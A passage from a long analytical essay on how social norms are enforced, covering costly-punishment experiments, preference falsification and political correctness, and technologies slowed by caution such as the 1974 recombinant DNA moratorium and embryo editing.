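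Punishers still have trouble becoming established when they are rare. If groups form at random, a rare punisher will usually be the only one in her group, so she will bear the burden of signalling her willingness to punish and get no response. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that punishment can spread when it is initially rare if group members are slightly related, about as closely as genetic studies suggest hunter-gatherers are. Fowler (2005) instead lets people stay out of a joint project and receive a small fixed payoff. When defectors have ruined the project, most people stay out, so a newly arrived punisher has hardly anyone to punish.

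Axelrod thinks that informal norms are best at preventing many small violations, which take little effort to punish, and that law is better at preventing rare but large ones, because the state can pay for enforcement. Informal norms may therefore be poor at preventing acts like the release of sulphate particles. Punishment can deter such an act only if whoever is considering it expects the penalty, and a powerful country may not much fear its neighbours' disapproval.

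### Paying to punish strangers

In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported an experiment that tested whether people would punish others at their own expense. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units per round. Students could keep the money or put some or all of it into a shared project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so a student lost 0.6 units for each unit contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each got 32 units, but a student who contributed nothing while the other three gave everything got 44.

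In half of the rounds, students could see what the others had given and pay to punish them. Each unit a punisher spent took three units from the target. The experimenters changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If a free rider gave more after being punished, the benefit would go to the members of his new groups and not to the punisher.

Even so, 84 percent of the students punished someone at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. Over three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while about three quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without it. When Fehr and Gächter described free riders to the students, most said they would feel very angry with them, which is probably why many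 were willing to pay to punish.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles note that in experiments like this, the combined losses to punishers and their targets often exceed the gains from better cooperation. The length of the experiment makes a difference. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton had some groups play together for 50 rounds. By the later rounds, the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep people contributing, and groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't.

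In a similar experiment, also published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter tested 1,120 participants in sixteen cities. This time the groups stayed together for ten rounds. In every city some people punished free riders, but in several cities people also often punished those who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, for example, and common in Athens and Muscat. When participants could punish, they contributed an average of about 18 of their 20 units in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens.

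Revenge may explain some of this. Participants didn't know who had punished them, but someone who had contributed little could guess that it was one of the generous members and punish them in return. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found weaker disapproval of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* also reports that it is less common in richer countries. These are correlations among sixteen groups made up mostly of students, so they can't establish why the cities differed. But they do show that people given the power to punish don't necessarily use it to support cooperation.

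### What people do outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that such experiments are good evidence about people's emotions but poor evidence about how real groups sustain cooperation. Participants can punish by pressing a key, and their targets can't retaliate outside the laboratory. Guala reviewed anthropological and historical accounts of small societies and found very few cases of individuals punishing others at a loss to themselves, although the experiments suggest that people do this. People mostly gossiped about offenders, mocked them or moved away from them. Violent punishment sometimes happened, but usually after the group had agreed on it. In some cases the offender's own relatives carried it out, so that nobody would need to avenge him.

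Punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. A visitor to the office with the iron hats might stay for months without seeing a single snub. We therefore can't tell how much a group relies on punishment by counting how often it occurs. We would learn more by breaking a rule on purpose and seeing what happens.

In a study published in 2012, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors in the Athens underground drop litter or block the left side of an escalator, where people expect to walk past. Bystanders rebuked roughly one in five of the people blocking the escalator and very few of those who littered. This is roughly what we would expect from second-order free riding, since blocking the escalator delays whoever is behind, while litter affects everyone. In a later experiment at a German railway station, with Bettina Rockenbach, the actors also dropped some belongings, and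 strangers were less willing to help those who had just littered. When bystanders could punish by withholding help, they were less likely to confront the litterer.

These experiments involved strangers, but people enforce many norms among friends, relatives and colleagues. Catherine Molho, Joshua Tybur, Paul Van Lange and Daniel Balliet (2020) asked 257 people to report norm violations in their daily lives and how they responded. Participants described 1,507 violations. They were more likely to confront the offender if they were the victim, had more power than the offender, or valued the relationship. They were more likely to gossip if they had less power, valued the offender less, or thought the violation was severe.

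People gossip more about serious violations, perhaps because those who commit them are more dangerous to confront. Participants keeping diaries might forget incidents or describe their responses too kindly. Still, the results fit Guala's account fairly well, since people often respond to violations but adjust the response to the risk they might face.

Punishers could also benefit from a good reputation if others admired them for standing up for the rules. Eriksson (2017), in *Informal punishment of non-cooperators*, questions whether they gain one, and whether they are really altruistic. The German station experiment gives his doubts some support, because strangers didn't reward people who had confronted a litterer.

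Guala's argument seems strongest against the idea that lone individuals routinely make sacrifices to enforce norms. It is much weaker against models in which people punish with little sacrifice or together, because those are the forms of punishment he found. It also does not show that the disposition to punish is unimportant, since the anger that Fehr and Gächter recorded may make people willing to join in once someone else has started.

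### More recent simulations

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025) used simulations to study when punishment is worth its cost. In *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, players on a large grid share projects with their neighbours. Under one policy, some punishers doubled both the fine and what they spent on it in groups where at least half of the members cooperated. Under the other, they doubled both where cooperators were in the minority. The first policy eliminated defectors with fines about 15 percent lower than the second. Punishers who escalate among defectors spend heavily on punishing people who are surrounded by other defectors, whereas at the edge of a cooperative area, each defector who starts cooperating strengthens the nearby majority. Lee and colleagues describe this as a saving over uniform fines, but the comparison they report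 is between the two policies.

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, replaced the simple players with eight AI agents and gave them strategies based on those of Boyd and Richerson, including the moralist strategy. The agents split restaurant bills, so each had an incentive to order an expensive dish at the others' expense. When the penalty reduced the offender's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, strategies that punish displaced the one that defects until punished. When the researchers let the language model set the penalty, the defecting strategy took over.

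These simulations provide very little evidence about people. The researchers told each agent which strategy to follow and used a formula to determine when it would switch to a more successful one. They ran only six simulations, each with ten meals. The results mainly confirm that a penalty has to be large enough, which already followed from Boyd and Richerson's mathematics, though it is mildly interesting that the model didn't set a large enough penalty by itself.

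In Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), *Internal vs. External*, groups of six agents played a game much like Fehr and Gächter's. Some groups proposed and voted on their own rules. Others received fixed rules that a search program had developed in advance. These rules told them to contribute all ten of their tokens and pay to punish anyone who contributed less. Niranjani and colleagues report that none of the self-governing groups ever proposed punishment in thirty trials across three games, but their examples of these groups' rules include a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. It would be more accurate to say that the groups did not ask members to pay to punish one another.

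The rules with punishment worked better when the shared pool grew by half before the agents divided it. On a scale that combined productivity, survival and harm, groups with these rules scored 0.47 and self-governing groups 0.38. The researchers then made the pool shrink by a quarter, so every contribution wasted money. The fixed rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those who didn't. These groups now scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the self-governing groups and 0.51 for groups with no rules.

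The experiment gives a simple example of punishment enforcing a rule that has stopped being useful. It doesn't show that a human group would have kept the rules, because the agents had no way to abandon them.

### Strong norms and good norms

People have enforced much worse rules than the one about iron hats. In 1804, Aaron Burr challenged Alexander Hamilton to a duel and killed him. The night before the duel, Hamilton wrote down his reasons not to fight. He objected to bloodshed in a private fight that the law forbade, he had a wife and children, he owed people money, he bore Burr no ill will, and he had much to lose and little to gain. He fought anyway because he thought that a man who defied public opinion on duelling could no longer be useful in public life.

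Hamilton's reasoning was much like Ruth's. He thought the rule was wrong, but expected to lose more by breaking it than by obeying it. Axelrod notes that duelling kept this power for centuries and has since almost disappeared.

Metanorms can also help one group dominate another. In one version of Axelrod's simulation, one of two groups had twice as many members and lost only a third as much when punished. Without metanorms, even members of the stronger group left the punishing to one another, and both groups defected freely. With metanorms, the stronger group could control the weaker one much more easily than the weaker could control the stronger. In the Texas crowd, the man with the bottle was enforcing such a metanorm against another white man.

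The same mechanisms can protect queues, honest dealing and shared pastures. They explain why a norm can last when people are tempted to break it, but they work equally well whether the norm helps everyone, only the powerful, or nobody. To find out whether a norm is good, we have to look at what it does to people, as Hamilton did in his list.

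## Norms that few may believe in: political correctness

Grace suggests that real norms of political correctness may survive with very few people who believe in them, much as the iron hat rule in the imaginary office could survive with none. The phrase "political correctness" is usually an insult, mostly aimed at the political left, but in a neutral sense it covers any norm about what people may say in public. In that sense, political correctness exists both in a patriotic town where nobody dares criticise soldiers and in a university where nobody dares criticise affirmative action.

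Grace thinks that, besides committed proponents and people who join in out of fear, the enforcers may include some who object to violations because everyone else's behaviour has made the rule look like the accepted one.

Researchers can use a model to show that a norm could survive this way. To show that a real norm does, they would need to know what people privately think, whether those who doubt the norm punish others and, if so, why.

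### What a remark reveals about the speaker

In 1994, the economist Glenn Loury asked why people avoid saying things they believe and don't mean to be offensive. He answered that listeners use a remark to judge the speaker's values.

Suppose 20 of a club's 100 members dislike immigrants. Half of those 20 and half of the other 80 believe that immigration lowers some workers' wages, a factual claim that economists dispute. If everyone who believes this says so, 50 people speak, and 10 of them dislike immigrants. That is one in five, the same share as in the whole club, so listeners learn nothing from the remark about whether the speaker dislikes immigrants.

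Now suppose members begin to wonder whether people who raise the subject dislike immigrants. Loury assumes that those who share a community's values also care most about their good standing in it. So 30 of the 40 believers who have nothing against immigrants go quiet, while the 10 who dislike immigrants keep speaking. Half of the 20 remaining speakers now dislike immigrants. The suspicion has become more accurate, which gives the other 10 more reason to go quiet too.

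This process only requires listeners to draw a sensible conclusion about the people who still speak. It doesn't require zealots or fear of being punished for failing to punish others. Loury's explanation therefore competes with Grace's as well as supporting it, since both predict that people will keep quiet about things they believe.

Stephen Morris worked out a related model in 2001. Suppose a sociologist advises a mayor about a programme to help a minority group find work. There is an 80 percent chance that she wants what the mayor wants. Otherwise she is prejudiced and will always advise against the programme. The evidence is equally likely to favour the programme or not. If an unprejudiced adviser reports the evidence honestly, there is a 40 percent chance that the mayor hears an honest "no" and a 20 percent chance that he hears a prejudiced one. He should therefore think it only two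 thirds likely that she is unprejudiced if she says "no", but he can be certain of it if she says "yes".

An honest "no" therefore damages the adviser's reputation, and she may have a good reason to care, since she wants the mayor to listen to her next year. If next year's decision matters enough, she will recommend the programme whatever the evidence shows. The mayor will realise this and learn nothing from her, although they want the same thing. This is a serious drawback for any group that relies on sharing information, as people do about sand, because a norm that stops people from saying the wrong thing may also stop them from correcting a mistake.

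Neither model explains why anyone would make the effort to attack a speaker. In *Cancel Culture and Social Learning*, Marinovic, Cianciaruso and Guttman (2022) study a model in which listeners can attack, and find that attacks and self-censorship arise only if there is some chance that the listener benefits directly from attacking a dissenter.

### Public support and private doubt

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), a person deciding what to say weighs her reputation against the discomfort of not speaking her mind. The outcome she would like hardly affects her choice, because one voice in a large society rarely changes the outcome.

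Kuran's main example is the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Many people supported their governments in public partly because they feared that their neighbours would denounce them, though some of those neighbours were pretending too. Once a few people protested openly in 1989, others needed less courage to join them, much as in Granovetter's crowd. When pollsters asked East Germans a few months later whether they had expected such a revolution, only 5 percent said yes, and another 18 percent said yes, but not so soon.

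The theory explains this surprise well, because preference falsification hides opponents from one another. For the same reason, it is hard to use the theory to predict when a norm will collapse. People's later accounts are also unreliable, since former supporters of a fallen regime have reason to say they always opposed it. And these governments had secret police, so their fall is weak evidence about norms that only peers enforce.

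Preference falsification often leads to pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman reported in 1975 that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed their fellow students were.

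If pluralistic ignorance is all that supports a norm, telling people what others really think should weaken it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men in their study privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Thirty-two percent of the men who were told signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest.

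That is a sizeable effect for one piece of information. But more than two thirds of the informed men still didn't sign up, even though signing up didn't require them to defy anybody in public. Learning that others privately agree with her may not help a dissenter much if they will still punish her for speaking out.

### How five believers can recruit a thousand people

In Hans Christian Andersen's story, swindlers sell an emperor clothes that they claim are invisible to fools. Everyone admires the clothes until a child laughs. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) ask in *The Emperor's Dilemma* how a few people could get a whole population to enforce a rule it dislikes, so that people would punish the child for laughing.

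They simulated a population of 1,000 people. In some versions everyone could see everyone else, and in others people were on a grid and could see only their eight nearest neighbours. True believers always obey the rule. On the grid, they press their neighbours to obey it if at least two of the eight don't. Everyone else is a doubter who privately opposes the rule, with a conviction between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on a doubter is the share of her neighbours who press for the rule minus the share who press against it. She obeys if the pressure exceeds her conviction. She also presses others to obey if the pressure exceeds her conviction by more than 0.125, which represents the burden of speaking up.

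A doubter with a conviction of 0.2 obeys if two of her eight neighbours press her and nobody presses the other way, because the pressure is then 0.25. If a third neighbour joins them, the pressure rises to 0.375 and she starts pressing others herself.

| Whom people can see | True believers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Fewer than 1% | The rule fails |
| Everyone | About a third | The rule spreads |
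| Eight neighbours | Five, scattered | The rule fails |
| Eight neighbours | Five, close together | Nearly everyone obeys and enforces the rule |
| Eight people, with more than a tenth of the ties random | A few, close together | The rule fails |

Scattered believers fail to spread the rule because a doubter rarely has more than one of them as a neighbour. When three believers live side by side, some doubters have all three as neighbours and face a pressure of 0.375, which is enough to make about two thirds of doubters enforce the rule. These doubters then press their own neighbours, and the rule spreads across the grid. Eventually the believers can stop enforcing the rule because the doubters enforce it.

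Random ties prevent this because a doubter shares fewer neighbours with the people already enforcing the rule and sees more of the wider population, where hardly anyone supports it. Centola and colleagues conclude that an unpopular norm spreads when people mistake the views around them for everyone's views.

More believers don't always make a rule more widely obeyed. A believer who sees everyone around her obeying the rule has no reason to enforce it. So if believers make up 90 percent of the population and live scattered among the doubters, the few doubters can break the rule without being punished.

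In one version, doubters who had enforced the rule for long enough came to believe in it, yet the rule collapsed despite gaining believers. The converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressing others to obey, and by the end two thirds of the population refused. This result depends on the converts being lukewarm. Real converts are sometimes zealous, and a population of zealous converts might have kept the rule going.

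The simulation supports Grace's claim that a norm could persist with very few believers. But it gives the believers unlimited conviction, while any doubter will obey once the neighbours pressing for the rule outnumber those pressing against it by four. The rule still spread when the researchers added as many opponents as believers and made them unable to give in. The test would be harder if all the doubters could resist more pressure.

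The results have unclear implications for social media. Users can hear from strangers all over the world, which in the simulation would protect them, but they hear mostly from people who post a lot. In 2019, the Pew Research Center estimated that 10 percent of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of American adults' tweets about national politics. A user could follow hundreds of accounts and still get a very misleading impression of what most people think.

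Small circles can also make people better informed. In a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, the sociologist James Kitts found that residents overestimated their housemates' support for the ban on meat. But unlike the doubters in the simulation, who never confide in anyone, friends tended to admit to each other that they broke the ban, so residents with close friends in the house estimated support for it more accurately.

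### Enforcing a judgment you don't share

Grace's doubters punish others because they fear punishment for staying silent. The motive is slightly different in the simulation, where doubters have obeyed the rule and worry that others will notice they don't believe in it. They try to look sincere by criticising anyone who breaks it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether people do this.

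In one experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B came from the same bottle, and the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each student saw computer-generated ratings that appeared to come from other tasters. Four tasters praised A and rated B lower than the vinegary C. After the student rated the wines, a fifth taster rated A and B the same. The student then graded the other tasters' ability, either anonymously or in front of the group.

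Just over half of the students went along with the majority and rated B below A. These students favoured the lone dissenter when their grades were anonymous, but favoured the majority when the group would see their grades. Students who hadn't conformed favoured the dissenter in both cases.

In another experiment, researchers gave 76 students a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as a parody of academic nonsense, and attributed it to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4, while those who rated it after four admirers had rated it gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the passage graded its lone critic about the same as its admirers when grading in private, but lower when grading in public.

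These results are good evidence that some people will publicly criticise a person whom they wouldn't criticise in private, but weaker evidence of what those people believed. Eleven students rated B above A, although the wines were identical and the majority said the opposite. Tasting is evidently imprecise, so some of the 27 "conformists" may really have preferred cup A. The researchers randomly decided whose grades would be public, but the students chose whether to conform.

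False enforcement may also require some uncertainty. In a pilot with 18 students, the computer's tasters praised the vinegary wine, and the students rejected their verdict. Willer and colleagues add that criticising others took no effort or risk in their experiments, and that people would probably criticise less if it did.

A last experiment tested whether false enforcement makes public praise seem sincere. Forty-five students read about a person who had publicly praised the Sokal passage, and guessed how he had rated it in an anonymous questionnaire. They guessed 7.73 out of 10 if he had also given a critic of the passage a low grade, and 6.31 if he had graded everyone equally.

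In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) found an exception. They asked 509 Americans to read a story about six new students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. In public, five oppose a ban and one supports it. It then emerges that two of the six supported a ban in an anonymous questionnaire, and the open supporter hints that he knows who the other is. One of the remaining students then calls his opinion "not valid at all".

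Readers rated how likely this critic was to be the secret supporter, from 1 to 10. When an administrator had asked the students to assess one another, he scored 4.62 if he criticised the supporter and 6.74 if he said that all the opinions were equally valid, so criticising the supporter made him look more sincere. But when he criticised the supporter without being asked, he scored 6.02, compared with 3.83 for the students who stayed silent, apparently because readers questioned his motive for speaking up.

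A secret doubter who wants to look sincere should therefore criticise others when someone asks for her opinion, and otherwise keep quiet. This limits Grace's mechanism, because fear can make doubters enforce a norm only where people notice silence. They may notice it at a meeting where everyone has to comment in turn, or when colleagues collect signatures for a letter. In most conversations they won't, and Kim and Zuckerman Sivan suspect that people often leave norms unenforced for this reason. The readers in their study judged imaginary students, whereas real acquaintances would know more about the critic.

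### Students' opinions in public and in private

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara to rate their agreement with statements on topics such as removing Confederate statues, using people's preferred pronouns, trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. Some were told their answers would stay anonymous. Others saw hints that fellow students might receive their answers along with their names.

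On average, answers in the public group were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students thought more acceptable on campus. If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move a student from the middle of the private group to about its 60th percentile. Moderates and conservatives shifted considerably more than liberals, so the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

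A shift like this hides information only when people differ in how much they exaggerate. If every student added two points to her real opinion, listeners could subtract two and know exactly what she thought. Most people read letters of recommendation this way. But if some students exaggerate more than others, a public 8 out of 10 could come from an enthusiast who means it or from a nervous student whose real answer is 5. Braghieri compared how much public and private answers revealed about students' backgrounds and about choices they made with something at stake. By this measure, the public answers contained 25 to 50 percent less information.

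He also paid other students to predict the results. They guessed the average shift fairly well but misjudged which students accounted for it. Most did not identify political ideology as the main difference, and many wrongly thought that white students and men had shifted more than others. They also greatly overestimated how much public agreement with some of the statements revealed about a person's politics.

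Braghieri later extended the study to San Diego. According to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, the published article puts the loss of information at 30 to 50 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that people misstate their political opinions under social pressure. But it doesn't show that few students believed in the norms. The average shift was modest, and liberals, who changed their answers least, seem mostly to have meant what they said. The experiment also measured only what students said about issues, so we don't know whether the doubters would have joined in a public shaming.

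In *Justifying Dissent* (2023), Bursztyn and four colleagues studied the penalty itself. They recruited American liberals who opposed the movement to "defund the police" and asked whether they would post a tweet saying so. All had read an article by a Princeton professor arguing that police reduce violent crime. One version of the tweet said that the person posting it had seen the article before joining the campaign against defunding, and the other said afterwards.

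People were more willing to post the version in which the article came first. Other liberals who saw that version thought the author less prejudiced and were less inclined to penalise them. In a similar experiment, an excuse also made conservatives more willing to oppose immigration in public.

The two tweets took the same side and cited the same article, so readers were judging what the opinion revealed about the author, as Loury would predict, and not simply punishing the opinion itself. The article gave the author an innocent reason for doing something odd, as an invitation to a costume party does. If readers had been punishing people only to avoid punishment themselves, it is less obvious why the order of events would have mattered, though they may have felt safer sparing an author who had an excuse.

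### Who holds back, and from whom

In a 2020 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, 62 percent of Americans agreed that the political climate prevented them from saying things they believed because others might find them offensive. The figure was 77 percent among Republicans, 52 percent among Democrats and 42 percent among people who called themselves strongly liberal. The political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland compared older surveys with recent ones and found that the share of Americans who felt less free to speak their minds than they used to rose from 13 percent in 1954, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists, to 40 percent in 2019.

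Such surveys show that many people hold back opinions, but not that most others share those opinions. A man may keep quiet about his brother-in-law's religion because he wants a pleasant dinner. People may also have become more willing to complain that they can't speak freely.

In August 2025, Forest Romm and Kevin Waldman, two researchers at Northwestern University, reported on confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern and the University of Michigan. They said that 88 percent of the students had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. Braghieri's modest average shift would suggest far less falsification. Both results could be right, since the 88 percent counts anyone who has pretended even once. But Romm and Waldman announced their result in a newspaper article with few details of their methods, so it deserves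 less weight.

Pressure also comes from the right, and it occurs on subjects that don't divide neatly into left and right. In the Cato survey, half of strong liberals would have supported firing a business executive for donating to Donald Trump's campaign, and 36 percent of strong conservatives would have supported firing one for donating to Joe Biden's. In a survey of American scholars of the Middle East in late 2023, 82 percent said they censored themselves when they spoke professionally about Israel and the Palestinians. Most of them said they mainly held back criticism of Israel.

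After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people collected and publicised comments that seemed to mock or excuse the killing. By November, Reuters had counted more than 600 people whose employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined them over such comments. Much of this looked like the public shaming that Grace describes, but it wasn't entirely decentralised, because Vice President JD Vance had urged people to contact the employers of anyone celebrating the death.

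It is harder to say whether the norms people usually call politically correct have weakened. In 2024, *The Economist* looked at opinion polls, the language of newspapers and academic papers, and the behaviour of companies. It concluded that progressive ideas about race and gender had been losing influence since about 2021 or 2022. Such a decline could mean that fewer people believe in the norms, fewer are afraid to break them, or both.

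One earlier experiment suggests that fear can disappear quickly. Two weeks before the 2016 presidential election, Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people in strongly Republican states a chance to support an anti-immigration organisation. Fifty-four percent accepted when the choice was private, but only 34 percent did when they thought someone might find out. The gap vanished among people whom the researchers had first told that Trump was certain to win their state. Their private willingness had not risen, so they seem to have learned that the view was more acceptable than they had thought, rather than changed their minds about immigration.

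### Sincerity, courtesy and the staff handbook

Many people follow speech norms because they agree with them. In 1958, 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, and in 2021, 94 percent did. Some of that change may be pretence, but these marriages have also become far more common, which pretence is unlikely to explain. Someone who approves of such marriages has a reason to object when a colleague sneers at one, even without fearing anyone's disapproval.

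Sincere belief can also grow out of a norm. *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2020) proposes a model in which people come to hold acceptable opinions partly through persuasion and partly because they look for reasons to believe what is convenient. The same population can also settle into norms with more or less pressure to conform. A norm that few people believe in at first, and that most follow out of fear, might therefore become widely believed and need little punishment. A survey taken only at that later stage would not show the role fear had played.

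Courtesy is another reason to avoid a remark. A woman may stop using an old word for disabled people because a disabled friend dislikes it, even if she thinks the word is harmless and knows the friend would never reproach her. Employers and universities also have written rules about harassment and discrimination, some of them backed by law. An employee may follow these rules because she fears her manager rather than her colleagues.

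These explanations make different predictions, at least in simple cases.

| Main reason for avoiding a remark | If nobody could identify the speaker | If most people turned out to disagree with the norm | If nobody whom the remark might hurt could hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of peers | Many would make it | Some would make it | They would still avoid it |
| Agreement with the norm | They would still avoid it | They would still avoid it | Most would still avoid it |
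| Courtesy | They would still avoid it | They would still avoid it | Many would make it |
| Fear of an employer's rules | Many would make it | They would still avoid it | They would still avoid it |

The first column alone can't separate fear of peers from fear of an employer, and most of the experiments on speech vary only whether a speaker is anonymous. People may also soften what they say in public for reasons other than fear. A student who softens her answer when classmates will see it may be afraid of them, or she may not want to upset the one whose family the question is about. Researchers could learn more by also varying who hears the remark, or by comparing employees before and after a company changes its rules.

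The evidence seems to favour a milder version of Grace's hypothesis for the norms researchers have studied. Many people believe in these norms, but fear makes support for them look stronger than it is. The experiments with wine and the Sokal passage show that people will sometimes enforce a judgment they don't share, but the judgments were trivial and easy to enforce. We still don't know how many of the people who join in a real public shaming privately think the target did nothing wrong.

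Researchers could test Grace's account fairly directly by recording employees' private opinions of a speech norm, waiting a few months, and then showing them a colleague's remark that breaks it. Some employees would have to respond by name, while others could stay silent without anyone knowing they had seen the remark. If employees who privately rejected the norm criticised the colleague mainly when others would notice their silence, the account would have much better support. If nearly all the criticism came from people who had privately endorsed the norm, researchers would have little need to suppose that anyone was pretending.

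## Technologies slowed by norms and caution

A company or country that leaves a valuable technology alone may give up billions. Grace thinks people still often leave valuable technologies alone or slow them down out of caution, even when the caution is probably excessive, and that countries with quite different cultures have arrived at similar restraints.

Her evidence is a list of about ten examples, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, recreational drugs, geoengineering and much medical research. She guesses that these have substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics make them progress far more slowly than they could. She took some inspiration from a spreadsheet by the researcher Matthijs Maas and from GPT-3, an early language model. She doubts one entry, since nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful.

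The entries also involve different kinds of restraint. For about thirty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that Grace says kills 500,000 people a year. The FDA was being cautious, but it used legal powers to impose the ban. Grace would still count the ban, because she expects caution to come partly from local laws that happen to be similar, but it is weak evidence of what norms can do without laws.

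Progress can also be slow when nobody objects to it. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. But if neglect alone could delay penicillin for eleven years, it may explain some of her other examples too.

### Seven months without certain experiments

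In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make new toxins, or genes from animal viruses. The signatories had no evidence that such work had harmed anyone, but they thought nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. No law forbade the experiments and the signatories couldn't punish anyone who did them, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

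The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Nobel laureates argued on both sides. According to the historian Luis Campos, the scientists began to set guidelines only after lawyers had mentioned liability. People often remember the meeting as a model of scientific self-government, though.

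The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued rules in June 1976. It relaxed them considerably in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, as experience made the original fears look exaggerated. By 1982 the FDA had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

Shared information probably started the moratorium but can't fully explain it, because some biologists thought the risk was tiny. A laboratory that stopped alone might have lost a discovery to a rival. Once leaders of the field had publicly asked everyone to stop, each laboratory had reason to expect the others to stop too, as in the assurance game. Anyone who carried on would have had to present the results to colleagues who had held back. Many scientists also hoped that politicians would leave them alone if they restrained themselves.

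Peer pressure was the only means of enforcement for a short time. From 1976, American biologists who broke the rules on recombinant DNA risked losing their NIH grants. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

The moratorium only delayed certain experiments for a few months, so it doesn't show that scientists can give up a valuable technology. But Berg and his colleagues had only wanted time to assess the risks, and the moratorium succeeded by Grace's standard, which counts halting a line of work until people are confident of its safety as one way of slowing down.

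### Human cloning and edited babies

Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys in 2017. Many countries prohibit cloning babies, but the United States has no federal law against it. A better explanation than the bans is that few people want a clone and the method usually fails. Researchers in Shanghai implanted 79 embryos in 21 female monkeys to get two healthy clones from fetal cells. Low demand alone seems a sufficient explanation, so human cloning is not good evidence that norms or caution slow technologies.

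Editing the genes of an embryo is a harder case, because some parents would want it. The child can pass the change on to later generations. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to create a baby this way until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from passing it on, so the girls stood to gain little.

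His peers condemned him within days, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement against him. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several American scientists had learned of his plans or of the pregnancy before the announcement. Some told him that they disapproved, but none made it public. Each had a reason to let someone else object, like the people behind the queue-jumper.

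The norm therefore failed to stop the first person determined to break it, though the punishment may have deterred others. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have done it.

Much of the restraint here seems to come from laws and regulators. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and three colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. None explicitly allowed it. China's rules already forbade it when He Jiankui did his experiment, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering applications for trials.

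Grace writes that, as far as she knows, countries barely pursue human genetic manipulation even though they have no explicit agreement about it. About thirty countries do have one, because they have ratified a 1997 Council of Europe convention that forbids heritable changes. China, the United States and Britain have not ratified it, so her point holds for some of the countries best able to do the work. She adds that genetic manipulation would make countries more competitive, but a government that tried it would have to wait decades for the children to grow up.

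Parents give up less by forgoing embryo editing than it might seem, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the few who can't produce a healthy embryo, or people who want to improve a child in some other way. Editing also still causes unintended changes, which would put off many parents even if it were legal.

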